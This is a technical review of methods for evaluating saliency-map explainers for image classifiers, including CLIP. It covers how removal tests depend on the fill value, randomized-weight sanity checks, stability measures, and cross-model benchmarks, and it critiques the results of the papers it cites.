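Picard and colleagues found that the deletion ranking of 15 explainers changed so much between fill values that a researcher could favour a particular explainer by choosing the fill value. Their graphs show ranks but not how far apart the scores were. Some of the 15 are bound to have similar scores, and a tiny change can reorder those. The graphs are therefore strong evidence against trusting the exact order, but weaker evidence against trusting a large lead.

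The insertion ranking, based on 14,000 maps, was much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each partly filled image was to the classifier. They computed the distance between the image's features, meaning the classifier's internal description of it, and those of the nearest training image. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80 percent of the deletion score came from images close to it.

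This follows partly from how the two tests add up the output. In the earlier example with the dog's head, body, grass and sky, map 1 produced outputs of 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 in the deletion test and 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 in the insertion test. Images with at least half of their patches missing account for 20 percent of the deletion total but 42 percent of the insertion total. A good map makes the output fall early in deletion, so images with many missing patches add little to the total. Such images add more in insertion, because a good map makes the output rise while most of the image is still fill.

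Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly measures how the classifier handles unnatural images. It favours maps that turn the filled image back into something familiar in the fewest steps, and a map may do this well whatever the fill value. This is a plausible explanation for the stable ranking, but they did not test it directly, for instance by counting only the steps with natural images. A ranking that stays the same across fill values also isn't necessarily right.

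The stability may also be specific to the ResNet-50. In a test with a vision transformer, nine fill values and 6,000 maps, deletion was as unreliable as before, and insertion depended more on the fill value than it had with the ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues suspect that the model's architecture and training explain the difference. CLIP's image encoder is usually a vision transformer too, so the transformer result is more relevant here.

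### The best map of a linear model

Picard and colleagues' proof that the fill value matters even for a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, consists of two propositions. They are easier to check in a slightly more general form. Suppose that the fill replaces pixel i with a value that averages rᵢ. Removing the pixel then lowers the output, on average, by

cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

If a test removes d pixels one at a time, the pixel removed at step k stays missing for d − k + 1 steps. Summed over all steps, the output is

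d · f(x) − Σₖ (d − k + 1) c₍ₖ₎

where c₍ₖ₎ is the fall caused by the k-th pixel removed. This total is lowest when the pixels with the largest falls go first, so the best map for the deletion test is one that ranks pixels by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

Under the first proposition, when removed pixels are filled with zero, the best ranking for a linear model is by wᵢxᵢ. Gradient × Input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all rank its pixels this way. The proof in the appendix drops the minus sign before the sum, and it gives Integrated Gradients as half of wᵢxᵢ, which would break the sum rule, but neither error affects the conclusion.

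In the second proposition, the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. The sign does matter here, because the noise averages ½, which gives rᵢ = xᵢ + ½ and cᵢ = −wᵢ/2. Removing the pixels with the most negative weights therefore causes the largest falls. The signed gradient map puts the highest weights first, so it gets the worst possible deletion score. Picard and colleagues instead conclude that the gradient map and SmoothGrad, which both equal wᵢ for a linear model, get the best score. The signed gradient map would get the best score if the noise averaged less than zero, and every map would tie if it averaged exactly zero.

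The model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.2, 1), which also showed how a baseline can reverse a ranking, illustrates this. The gradient ranks feature 1 first, and Gradient × Input ranks feature 2 first. The table gives the expected output after each of the two removals, with the average in brackets:

| Fill | Feature 1 removed first | Feature 2 removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0, 0 (0.5) | 0.6, 0 (0.3) |
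| Noise added, average ½ | 3.1, 3.6 (3.35) | 2.1, 3.6 (2.85) |
| Noise subtracted, average ½ | 0.1, −0.4 (−0.15) | 1.1, −0.4 (0.35) |

Lower is better, so Gradient × Input wins in the first two rows and the gradient wins only in the third.

The broader claim still holds after the correction, because the best ranking still depends on the fill. The expression wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) is also exactly what Integrated Gradients computes for a linear model with baseline r. A deletion test therefore gives the best score to Integrated Gradients with a baseline that matches the fill, whether grey or black, so no fill value is neutral even for a linear model.

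The propositions explain only part of the experiment's results. The experiment's uniform fill replaces pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, so for a linear model it acts like a mid-grey fill. Picard and colleagues also show that the best order for deletion is the best order for insertion. A linear model would therefore make both rankings equally sensitive to the fill, so the greater stability of insertion must come from something nonlinear in the ResNet-50.

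### Empty regions and natural images

A good fill value should remove the information in a region and leave an image that still resembles the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the first by how far the classifier's logits fell and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the standard fills did well on both, and those that removed more information generally produced less natural images. The ResNet-50 also made confident predictions for most images that consisted entirely of fill, so a fill that looks empty to a person may still push the model toward some class.

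Generative models can fill the gap with a realistic background, but they can also restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose that a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map gives the snow the highest scores, so the deletion test removes it first, and the generative model uses the remaining snow nearby to paint it back in. The classifier's output hardly falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. In another example, Picard and colleagues removed pixels from one image in a random pattern and in a structured one. The generative model reconstructed nearly the same picture from both, so maps that selected these two sets of pixels would get similar deletion scores.

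Their own proposal is a fill image made for each model. They fix the strength r of every spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns lie:

φ* = argmin ‖h(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies into an image, and h is the model up to its second-to-last layer. At the minimum, the last layer receives values close to zero, so the logits come almost entirely from its constant terms. The fill images for nine models looked very different from one another, which supports the view that no single image is empty for every model.

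This fill gave a better trade-off than the standard ones. Part of the improvement is built in, because the measure of naturalness uses the model's own features. If the fill drives these features to zero, its distance from the training data can't exceed the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the fill ranks explainers more accurately. The optimisation run is itself a setting, since it may not reach the best solution and another run could produce a different fill image.

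Other researchers adjust the model instead of the fill. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear correction to the logits. In its experiments, this was enough to reduce missingness bias, the distortion that missing regions cause in a model's predictions. According to the paper, the bias may be harder to correct in some types of model.

ROAR, the test behind the ROAR+ scores for M2IB, retrains the classifier on images without their highest-scoring pixels, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) found that this can penalise a good map. Pixels with negative scores stay in the image, and they often lie on the object because they also count as evidence for another class. The retrained classifier learns to use them, so its accuracy stays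 high and the map appears to have missed the important pixels. Keeping the top-scoring pixels instead of removing them avoided this problem. But retraining also changes the model, so the retrained classifier's accuracy is only indirect evidence about the original one.

### Models that tolerate missing regions

The same fill can disrupt one model much more than another. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet-50 models with the same architecture but different training. When random regions were filled with the dataset's average colour, the ordinary model's confidence in the original class soon fell. The other model, whose training included heavily altered images, still recognised the class when most of the image was gone.

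Such tolerance can make a test uninformative. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explainers to eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of its tests, Faithfulness Correlation, changes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls more for sets with higher-scoring pixels. This test barely distinguished the explainers. *HiLRP* (2026) reports the same problem and attributes it to the architecture: removing an important region from a network that tolerates masking hardly changes the output, so a good map scores no better than a poor one.

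The test's settings may partly explain the result. Nishankar and colleagues changed 224 features at a time, less than half a percent of a 224 × 224-pixel image, and only 20 times per image. Few networks' outputs would change much in response. They state that the finding applies to this configuration.

### Combining two removal orders

To make the tests less dependent on the fill, Blücher and colleagues proposed the symmetric relevance gain, which Su and Luo later used for BiCAM. It is the average output when removal starts with the least important regions, minus the average when it starts with the most important. Removing the least important regions first produces the same images as an insertion test, in reverse order, so the measure equals insertion minus deletion when both tests run to the end. This equality does not hold for Zhao and colleagues' tests of CLIP, which stop halfway.

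The argument for combining the deletion and insertion orders is that the combined measure has the same range whatever the fill, while each test alone can separate explainers well only with some fills. Suppose that a harsh fill destroys the prediction quickly, and a random map gets an average output of 0.1. A good map can then improve on it by at most 0.1 in the deletion test, but by up to 0.9 in the insertion test. With a mild fill and a random average of 0.8, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2. The two limits add up to 1 with any fill.

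Blücher and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet images with 40 set-ups: five fills, four numbers of regions and the two ResNet-50 models. The choice of fill affected the random average most. The spread it caused was 0.19, against 0.07 for the number of regions and 0.06 for the model. Three of the explainers were the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), of which pLRP is a variant. Here is how they ranked, from best to worst, in an example with two of the fills:

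| Fill | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of a random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Content from a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients comes first or last depending on the fill, and reversing the order of removal reverses its position.

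Across all 40 set-ups, removing the most important regions first gave 17 different rankings of the explainers, and removing the least important first gave 23. The combined measure gave 7, which differed only in the order of adjacent or low-ranked explainers. Its scores also varied less across set-ups, with a standard deviation for LRP of about 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for either single order.

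Picard and colleagues then tried the combined measure with 12 explainers and 10 fills on a ResNet-50, and found that the ranking still depended on the fill. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the choice of fills, since the earlier ones removed less information. The number of explainers probably contributed as well, because 12 explainers form 66 pairs that can swap places, compared with 15 for the six in the earlier study.

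The linear model also suggests that the combined measure can't fully remove the effect of the fill. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the random map's score, and with it much of the variation between fills. But ranking by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) is best for both deletion and insertion, so it is also best for their difference, and this ranking still depends on the fill rᵢ.

Blücher and colleagues' final comparison shows a mild version of this effect. The test filled gaps by extending the surrounding colours into them. Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatched fill. The mismatched version still scored higher than LRP at 0.35, the gradient at 0.25 and Integrated Gradients at 0.23, although Integrated Gradients used only a zero baseline.

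### When darkness is the symptom

A dark region in a medical scan can be evidence for a diagnosis. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studied pressure maps of the oesophagus during swallowing, chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, and brain MRI scans with tumours. Some swallowing disorders show up as missing pressure, which the map records as values near zero. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives those areas almost no attribution, just as it does with the black pixels of a black cat.

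Geiger and colleagues argue that the baseline should show the same patient without the disease. It should give the classifier little evidence of disease, look like a real scan, and stay close to the original image. They generated such images with two kinds of generative model, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model, and compared them with standard baselines on 80 pressure maps, 263 X-rays and 277 brain scans. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell outside the region marked by experts, so lower values mean better localization:

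| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Pressure maps | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Average over 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The healthy versions gave better localization, though most of the attribution still fell outside the marked region. Geiger and colleagues also describe these maps as more faithful, but overlap scores don't measure faithfulness. If the healthy version differed from the scan only at the lesion, Integrated Gradients would have to put all the attribution there, and the map would look perfect even if the classifier also relied on a label in the corner of the X-ray.

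The researchers also ran removal tests, filling the removed areas with the scan's average value, the midpoint of its lowest and highest values, or the average of all healthy training scans. The results changed with the fill. As a check, they erased everything outside the marked region from the zero-baseline map. Removal guided by this restricted map did not consistently make the classifier's confidence fall fastest, so they decided not to use removal tests to judge the maps.

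The changes between fills are a good reason for caution, but the check with the restricted map is harder to interpret. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may use information outside the marked region. If it does, the restricted map should score poorly on a removal test. The fill may also have lowered the confidence by making the scans look unnatural, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

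### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used 116 test scans to compare four removal methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Three methods replaced a patch with a fixed intensity: a black or a white outside the range of the test scans, or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks attention to the patch, as CCI does, and so needs no fill value.

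Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to ordinary rollout, and Grad-SAM weights attention maps with gradients. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first. The deletion scores were as follows, with lower values better:

| Map | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
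| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, the best map beat the random one by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat the random one by 0.176. A researcher who had used only the black fill might have concluded that none of these explainers worked.

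Poolpol and colleagues write that the rankings depend strongly on the removal method, but their table supports a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places under all four methods, and only their order changed, by margins well within the confidence intervals. The order lower down is also uncertain, because GMAR, another variant of rollout, scores about 0.41 for attention masking in one table and 0.45 in another, which would put it either level with Grad-SAM or below HiResCAM.

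They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and leaves the other intensities unchanged. As in CCI, though, the remaining patches receive the blocked patch's attention weight. The classifier was also right for only 57 percent of the scans. A map can still be faithful to an inaccurate classifier, but stronger models may behave differently.

The study also revealed a problem unrelated to the fill. Unlike attention maps, gradient-based maps explain a specific class. To make the comparison more even, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475 and gradient attention rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and ordinary rollout 0.413. Much of the gradient-based maps' advantage over attention on these scans therefore came from being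 class-specific, which still helps a user who asks about one class.

### Results that hold across fill values

Large leads of one explainer over another on the same model seem to survive a change of fill value best. On the breast scans, the top two explainers stayed ahead under all four removal methods, although the black fill nearly erased their lead. Shapley values kept their lead over the other explainers even when they were computed with a different fill from the one used in the test. This pattern is tentative because the graphs of ranks in Picard and colleagues' retest of the combined measure don't show whether any large leads reversed.

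The order of explainers with similar scores usually changes with the fill. A finding that an explainer is no better than random is also unreliable if the fill is so harsh that every map gets nearly the same score. Scores from different fills aren't comparable, because even the random map's deletion score ranged from 0.355 to 0.512 on the breast scans. Comparisons between models are just as risky, since the two ResNet-50 models reacted very differently to the same grey regions.

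None of these audits tested CLIP. Grad-ECLIP's large lead over raw attention on ImageNet would probably hold with another fill value, but its lead of 0.001 over CLIP Surgery in the insertion test could easily reverse.

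## Tests that change the image, the weights or the model

Removal tests depend on how a model reacts to damaged images. Researchers have also compared whole maps before and after altering the image very slightly, replacing the trained weights with random numbers, or switching to a different model while keeping the same explainer.

### Maximum sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measured stability by the largest movement of the map that a small change to the image can cause. With g(x) as the map of image x,

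maximum sensitivity = max ‖g(x + e) − g(x)‖, over all changes e with ‖e‖ ≤ r

Here r limits the size of the change, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A lower maximum sensitivity means a more stable map. Suppose a map gives two regions scores of 0.6 and 0.2. One small change turns these into 0.6 and 0.3, which moves the map by 0.10. Another turns them into 0.5 and 0.3, which moves it by 0.14. If no other allowed change moves the map further, the maximum sensitivity is 0.14.

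Researchers can't try every possible change, so they sample a few and report the largest resulting shift in the attribution map. Nishankar and colleagues sampled three changes per image. The largest sampled shift may underestimate the true maximum but can't exceed it, and it tends to rise with the number of samples.

Maximum sensitivity favours flat maps, as do some of the stability measures that Myana and colleagues used. If four patches have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, swapping the first two scores changes the map by 1.13. Completely reversing the ranking of a nearly flat map with scores of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 changes it by only 0.03, although its Spearman correlation with the original map is −1.

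When an explainer's output depends on a random seed, maximum sensitivity includes differences between seeds as well as the effect of altering the image. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the seed, or measure the seed's effect by running the explainer on the unaltered image with two different seeds.

It is also possible to alter an image deliberately so that its map changes while the model's prediction stays the same.

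### CLIP's maps under small changes to the image

Calixto (2025), in *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*, a bachelor's thesis at the Federal University of Pernambuco, tested nine explainers on CLIP ViT-B/16 with 5,285 photographs of things such as dogs, frogs and planes. The changes shifted pixels by up to 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the 255 brightness levels. Each cell gives the similarity between the maps before and after the change, first for the smallest shift and then for the largest:

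| Explainer | Spearman correlation | SSIM | Overlap of the top 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.655 / 0.615 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.185 / 0.152 |
| Rollout | intermediate | 0.731 / 0.705 | 0.186 / 0.133 |
| Raw attention | intermediate | 0.877 / 0.868 | 0.154 / 0.119 |
| RISE | below 0.01 | about 0.386 | about 0.002 |

The ranking depends on the measure. Grad-ECLIP has the highest Spearman correlation of the nine explainers, but its SSIM is lower than that of most others. CLIP Surgery and M2IB have the next highest correlations, at 0.636 and 0.605. Raw attention has the highest SSIM by a wide margin, but Calixto warns that such maps may be stable because they hardly respond to the image. Windows that are blank in both maps also raise the SSIM of a map with only a few bright spots.

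The top-100 overlap is a strict measure for explainers that score patches. One patch of ViT-B/16 covers 256 pixels, so the top 100 pixels will often lie inside a single patch. The overlap then mostly measures whether the brightest patch stayed in the same place. This may be why raw attention's overlap was often 1 on one photograph and close to 0 on another.

RISE's very low overlap in this table may have little to do with the input changes. Two random sets of 100 pixels in a 224 × 224 image share 0.2 pixels on average, an overlap of 0.002, so the two RISE maps agreed about as well as chance. They also agreed equally badly at every size of change. If the changes were responsible, an eightfold increase should have reduced the agreement. RISE draws random masks, and using too few masks with a new seed each time would produce this pattern. Calixto mentions randomness as a cause but reports no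 repeat run on unaltered images, which would have shown whether it was responsible. Nishankar and colleagues, who fixed the seed, found RISE to be one of the most stable explainers.

Grad-ECLIP has no random step, so its correlation would be 1 if the image were unchanged. The correlation fell to 0.655 at the smallest change tested, 4 brightness levels, and fell only another 0.04 with larger changes. Most of the reordering therefore happens below 4 levels, which the thesis did not test.

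Calixto also chose the changes to raise CLIP's similarity score instead of drawing them at random, so the results probably overstate the effect of ordinary camera noise. Because the score changed, some of the change in the map may be correct, since a faithful map should change when the model starts to rely on different pixels.

### Random weights

An explainer can also be stable because it ignores the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

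An explainer fails the random-weights test if its map hardly changes when random weights replace the network's trained ones. A network with random weights can no longer recognise a bird in the photograph, so a map that still outlines the bird cannot be showing how the trained network recognised it. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps kept showing the edges in the photograph, much as a simple edge detector would. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

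Passing this check shows only that the map depends on the weights. An explainer that used the weights to seed a random number generator and returned the resulting noise would also pass. The check can therefore rule out an explainer, but it cannot show that an explainer's maps are faithful.

Whether a method fails the weight-randomization test can depend on whether the researcher compares the maps with their signs or as absolute values. Suppose an image has pixel values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a linear model has trained weights 3, 1, 2 and −1 and random weights −1, 2, −2 and 1. Gradient × Input then gives 0, 0, 2, −1 before randomization and 0, 0, −2, 1 after it. The black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are, so part of the image's structure always remains in the map. The Spearman correlation between the two maps is −1 with signs, but their absolute values are identical. Adebayo and colleagues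 reported rank correlations both with and without absolute values for this reason.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome of these checks also depends on the task. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, in which case even a sound explainer would produce similar maps for both. They built simple tasks to show that some of the original failures could be artifacts of the task.

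Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised randomizing layers from the top down in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. This order leaves the lower layers intact, so a channel that was strongly active stays strongly active. If two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and the weights above them are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the stronger channel still contributes more to the output 94 percent of the time. A correct map of the partly random network should therefore resemble the original map to some extent, but an explainer that shows this resemblance scores worse on the test than one that returns noise.

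Hedström and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the test with two new versions in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. The first averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that an explainer's own noise no longer helps it pass. The second randomizes the whole network at once and, instead of comparing maps, checks whether the map becomes more disorderly, as it should if the original map showed something the network had learned. Both versions still test only whether the map depends on the weights.

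Part of the result for CLIP's attention maps follows from the architecture, because attention weights are computed only from queries and keys. Randomizing the last layer's values, everything after them and the entire text encoder would make CLIP's score meaningless but leave the attention map unchanged. A Grad-ECLIP map would change, because its formula includes the values and the gradient of the score.

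### Eleven explainers on three models

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues asked whether an explainer that does well on one model also does well on another. They ran 11 explainers on ResNet-50, an ordinary ViT and CLIP, using up to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, such as CT slices, skin lesions and stained tissue. They used only images that the model classified correctly.

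For each model and dataset, they ranked the explainers on six measures and averaged the ranks. The measures were insertion, deletion, maximum sensitivity, infidelity (explained below), and two scores that restore the top regions of a blurred image. Kowsar and colleagues give the averages by type of image. Weighting these so that each of the 11 datasets counts once gives the following ranks, where lower is better and 6 is the middle:

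| Explainer | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Gradient | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Occlusion | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, random directions | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

A different explainer ranks first on each model. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that users should choose an explainer to suit their model and type of image, and they provide a chart for choosing one. Grad-CAM leads by a wide margin on the ViT, but the top four explainers on ResNet-50 are less than one place apart, and some details of the study suggest that gaps this small mean little.

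Comparing Guided Backpropagation with the plain gradient gives a rough idea of the noise in the ranks. Guided Backpropagation changes how signals travel back through ReLU units, but the ViT and CLIP use GELU instead, so it should return the plain gradient map. In the ImageNet results in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the two explainers have identical insertion and deletion scores on both models, and their other scores differ by at most 0.004. Yet the main paper gives them average ranks of 7.50 and 5.83 for CLIP on ImageNet, so the same map can end up with ranks 1.67 places apart. The dependence on ReLU also limits what the 2018 checks show about transformers, because an explainer that fails them on a convolutional network may be equivalent to a passing explainer on a transformer.

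In the supplement's ImageNet results, the two scores based on blurred images agree to three decimal places for every explainer on every model. They should differ, since one measures the model's confidence and the other whether its answer is correct. One set of results was probably entered twice, which would give it double weight in the average. The average ranks also differ between the paper and its supplement. For CLIP on ImageNet, SmoothGrad ranks first in the paper with an average of 2.83, but its average in the supplement is 5.50. The supplement's leader is IG-IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that filters noise at each step, with 3.33.

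According to the supplement, the ViT that Kowsar and colleagues tested on ImageNet had patches 16 pixels wide, while CLIP's were 32 pixels wide. They attribute the differences between the two models to training, because they say both use the ViT-B/32 architecture. But patch size alone could affect occlusion, which covered squares 10 pixels wide.

The CLIP results have a more basic limitation, because Kowsar and colleagues discarded the text encoder and computed the maps through the image encoder alone. They refer to classification targets but do not specify how they obtained a class score without text. The maps therefore do not explain the match between a photograph and a caption, which is what most users of CLIP want explained. The study also included no explainer built for CLIP.

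Each explainer ran in one fixed configuration. SmoothGrad used 25 copies and σ = 0.15, Integrated Gradients used a zero baseline and 50 steps, and occlusion moved its square 10 pixels at a time. Kim and colleagues nearly doubled the score of Integrated Gradients by changing only the baseline, so different settings could well have changed the ranking. The settings for the combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are also not entirely clear, because the paper lists 50 steps and 25 copies while the supplement lists 25 steps and 5 copies.

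### Stability and infidelity in the same benchmark

Kowsar and colleagues found that the explainers differed much more in stability than in faithfulness. On ImageNet with CLIP, maximum sensitivity ranged from 0.153 for IG-IDGI to 0.814 for SmoothGrad, while infidelity stayed between 0.131 and 0.150. Infidelity measures how well a map predicts the effect of random noise e on the output:

infidelity = average of (e · g(x) − (f(x) − f(x − e)))²

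The infidelity scores may vary so little because Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, and infidelity depends on the size of the map's values. For the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂, the gradient (2, 1) predicts every change in f exactly and has an infidelity of 0. Rescaling turns it into (1, 0), which has an infidelity of 2σ² for noise with standard deviation σ. Because rescaling can worsen the score of a perfect map, similar infidelity scores are weak evidence that the explainers are similarly faithful.

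Some of the stability results are also hard to interpret. Occlusion had a sensitivity of exactly 0 on ResNet-50 with ImageNet. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its fixed sliding window, but a fixed procedure guarantees the same map only if the image is unchanged. The window was also fixed for the ViT and CLIP, where occlusion scored 0.467 and 0.494. On ResNet-50 with two sets of CT images, occlusion scored 0.898 and 0.742.

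SmoothGrad was the least stable of the 11 explainers on ImageNet with all three models. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it was the second most stable of the 11 that could run on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues fixed the random seed, which may partly explain the difference. It can't fully explain it, because the combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also uses random noise and was among the most stable explainers in the first study. Until someone runs both procedures on the same maps, we can't conclude much about SmoothGrad in general from either result.

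### From convolutional networks to transformers

Nishankar and colleagues tested transfer more broadly but did not include CLIP. Their August 2026 study compares ResNet-50 with seven newer networks, most of them transformers that limit or simplify attention. For example, Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, and EfficientViT uses a formula without softmax that needs less computation.

They first ranked the explainers on each network by how often the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The Spearman correlation between rankings averaged 0.35 across all pairs of networks, and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the box in 98 percent of images on ResNet-50 and 93 percent on ViT-B/16, but in 55 percent on the larger EfficientViT, compared with 61 percent for a random point.

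The boxes are large, so high scores are easy to get. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM hit the box in every image, but Nishankar and colleagues found that only 51 percent of the map's total score lay inside the object's exact outline, compared with 18 percent for a random map. By this stricter measure, VarGrad, which uses the variance of SmoothGrad's noisy gradients instead of their average, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT by both measures.

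Stability transferred even less well between networks. When the 11 explainers that run on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are ranked by average maximum sensitivity, the correlation between the two networks' rankings is −0.14. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with a more elaborate weighting, was the most stable on ResNet-50 and the least stable on ViT-B/16.

The results for ViT-B/16 also illustrate how flatness produces stability. Sparseness is near 0 for a flat map and near 1 for one concentrated on a few pixels:

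| Explainer on ViT-B/16 | Maximum sensitivity | Sparseness | Brightest pixel in the box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.090 | 0.126 | 64 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.023 | 73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.406 | 85 |
| LIME | 1.677 | 0.870 | 87 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.706 | 93 |
| Gradient | 2.692 | 0.640 | 65 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.176 | 0.593 | 49 |

Rollout is the most stable of the 13 explainers, but its map is nearly flat, and its brightest pixel falls inside the box hardly more often than a random point does. The three most stable explainers also have the three flattest maps. Flatness doesn't fully explain stability, since the gradient map is less concentrated than Grad-CAM's but also less stable. Still, low sensitivity is a reason to choose an explainer only if its maps also distinguish one part of the image from another. Nishankar and colleagues advise using rollout only when stability matters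 more than precise location.

### Averages dominated by a few images

The figure of 17.176 for Grad-CAM++ does not describe a typical photograph. Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images and reported medians as well as averages:

| Network | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, average | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Images without a usable map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
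| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 18.1 | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 276 | about 23,000 | 16 |

On EfficientViT-B1, one image accounts for almost all of the average. Its value of 23,000, divided by the 84 images with a usable map, contributes 274 to the average, and all the other images together add about 2. By the median, Grad-CAM++ is slightly more stable than Grad-CAM on this network. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ is less stable than Grad-CAM on typical images, but by a factor of 8 rather than the 67 calculated from the averages.

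Nishankar and colleagues attribute the extreme values to a division in Grad-CAM++, which weights each position by a ratio of the form a/(2a + b). Here a is a second derivative and b combines third derivatives from the whole feature map. With a = 1, the weight is 10 if b = −1.9, 100 if b = −1.99, and −100 if b = −2.01. A tiny change to the image can therefore make a weight very large or change its sign. They argue that b is more likely to cancel 2a when every token attends to every other token. The medians fit this explanation for ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S, but not for EfficientViT-B1, where tokens also exchange information across the whole image.

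In the same rerun, plain Grad-CAM's average sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 0.27, compared with 1.94 in the main test. This sevenfold difference is about as large as many of the differences between explainers, and Nishankar and colleagues attribute it to the software and the choice of layer. Like Kowsar and colleagues, they ran each explainer at a single setting, so their results rank particular configurations. The networks also ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the study cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

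### Adversarially trained CLIP

Another possible response to CLIP's noisy maps is to change CLIP itself. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned its image encoder for two passes through ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the small change that moved its embedding furthest, then adjusted the encoder to keep the changed image's embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the unchanged image. The training needs no captions and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

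Gong and colleagues show that, for small changes, training on the similarity score in this way is approximately the same as adding a penalty on the SmoothGrad map of that score. For each entry u of the map, the penalty is proportional to

u²/(2η) if |u| ≤ η, and |u| − η/2 otherwise

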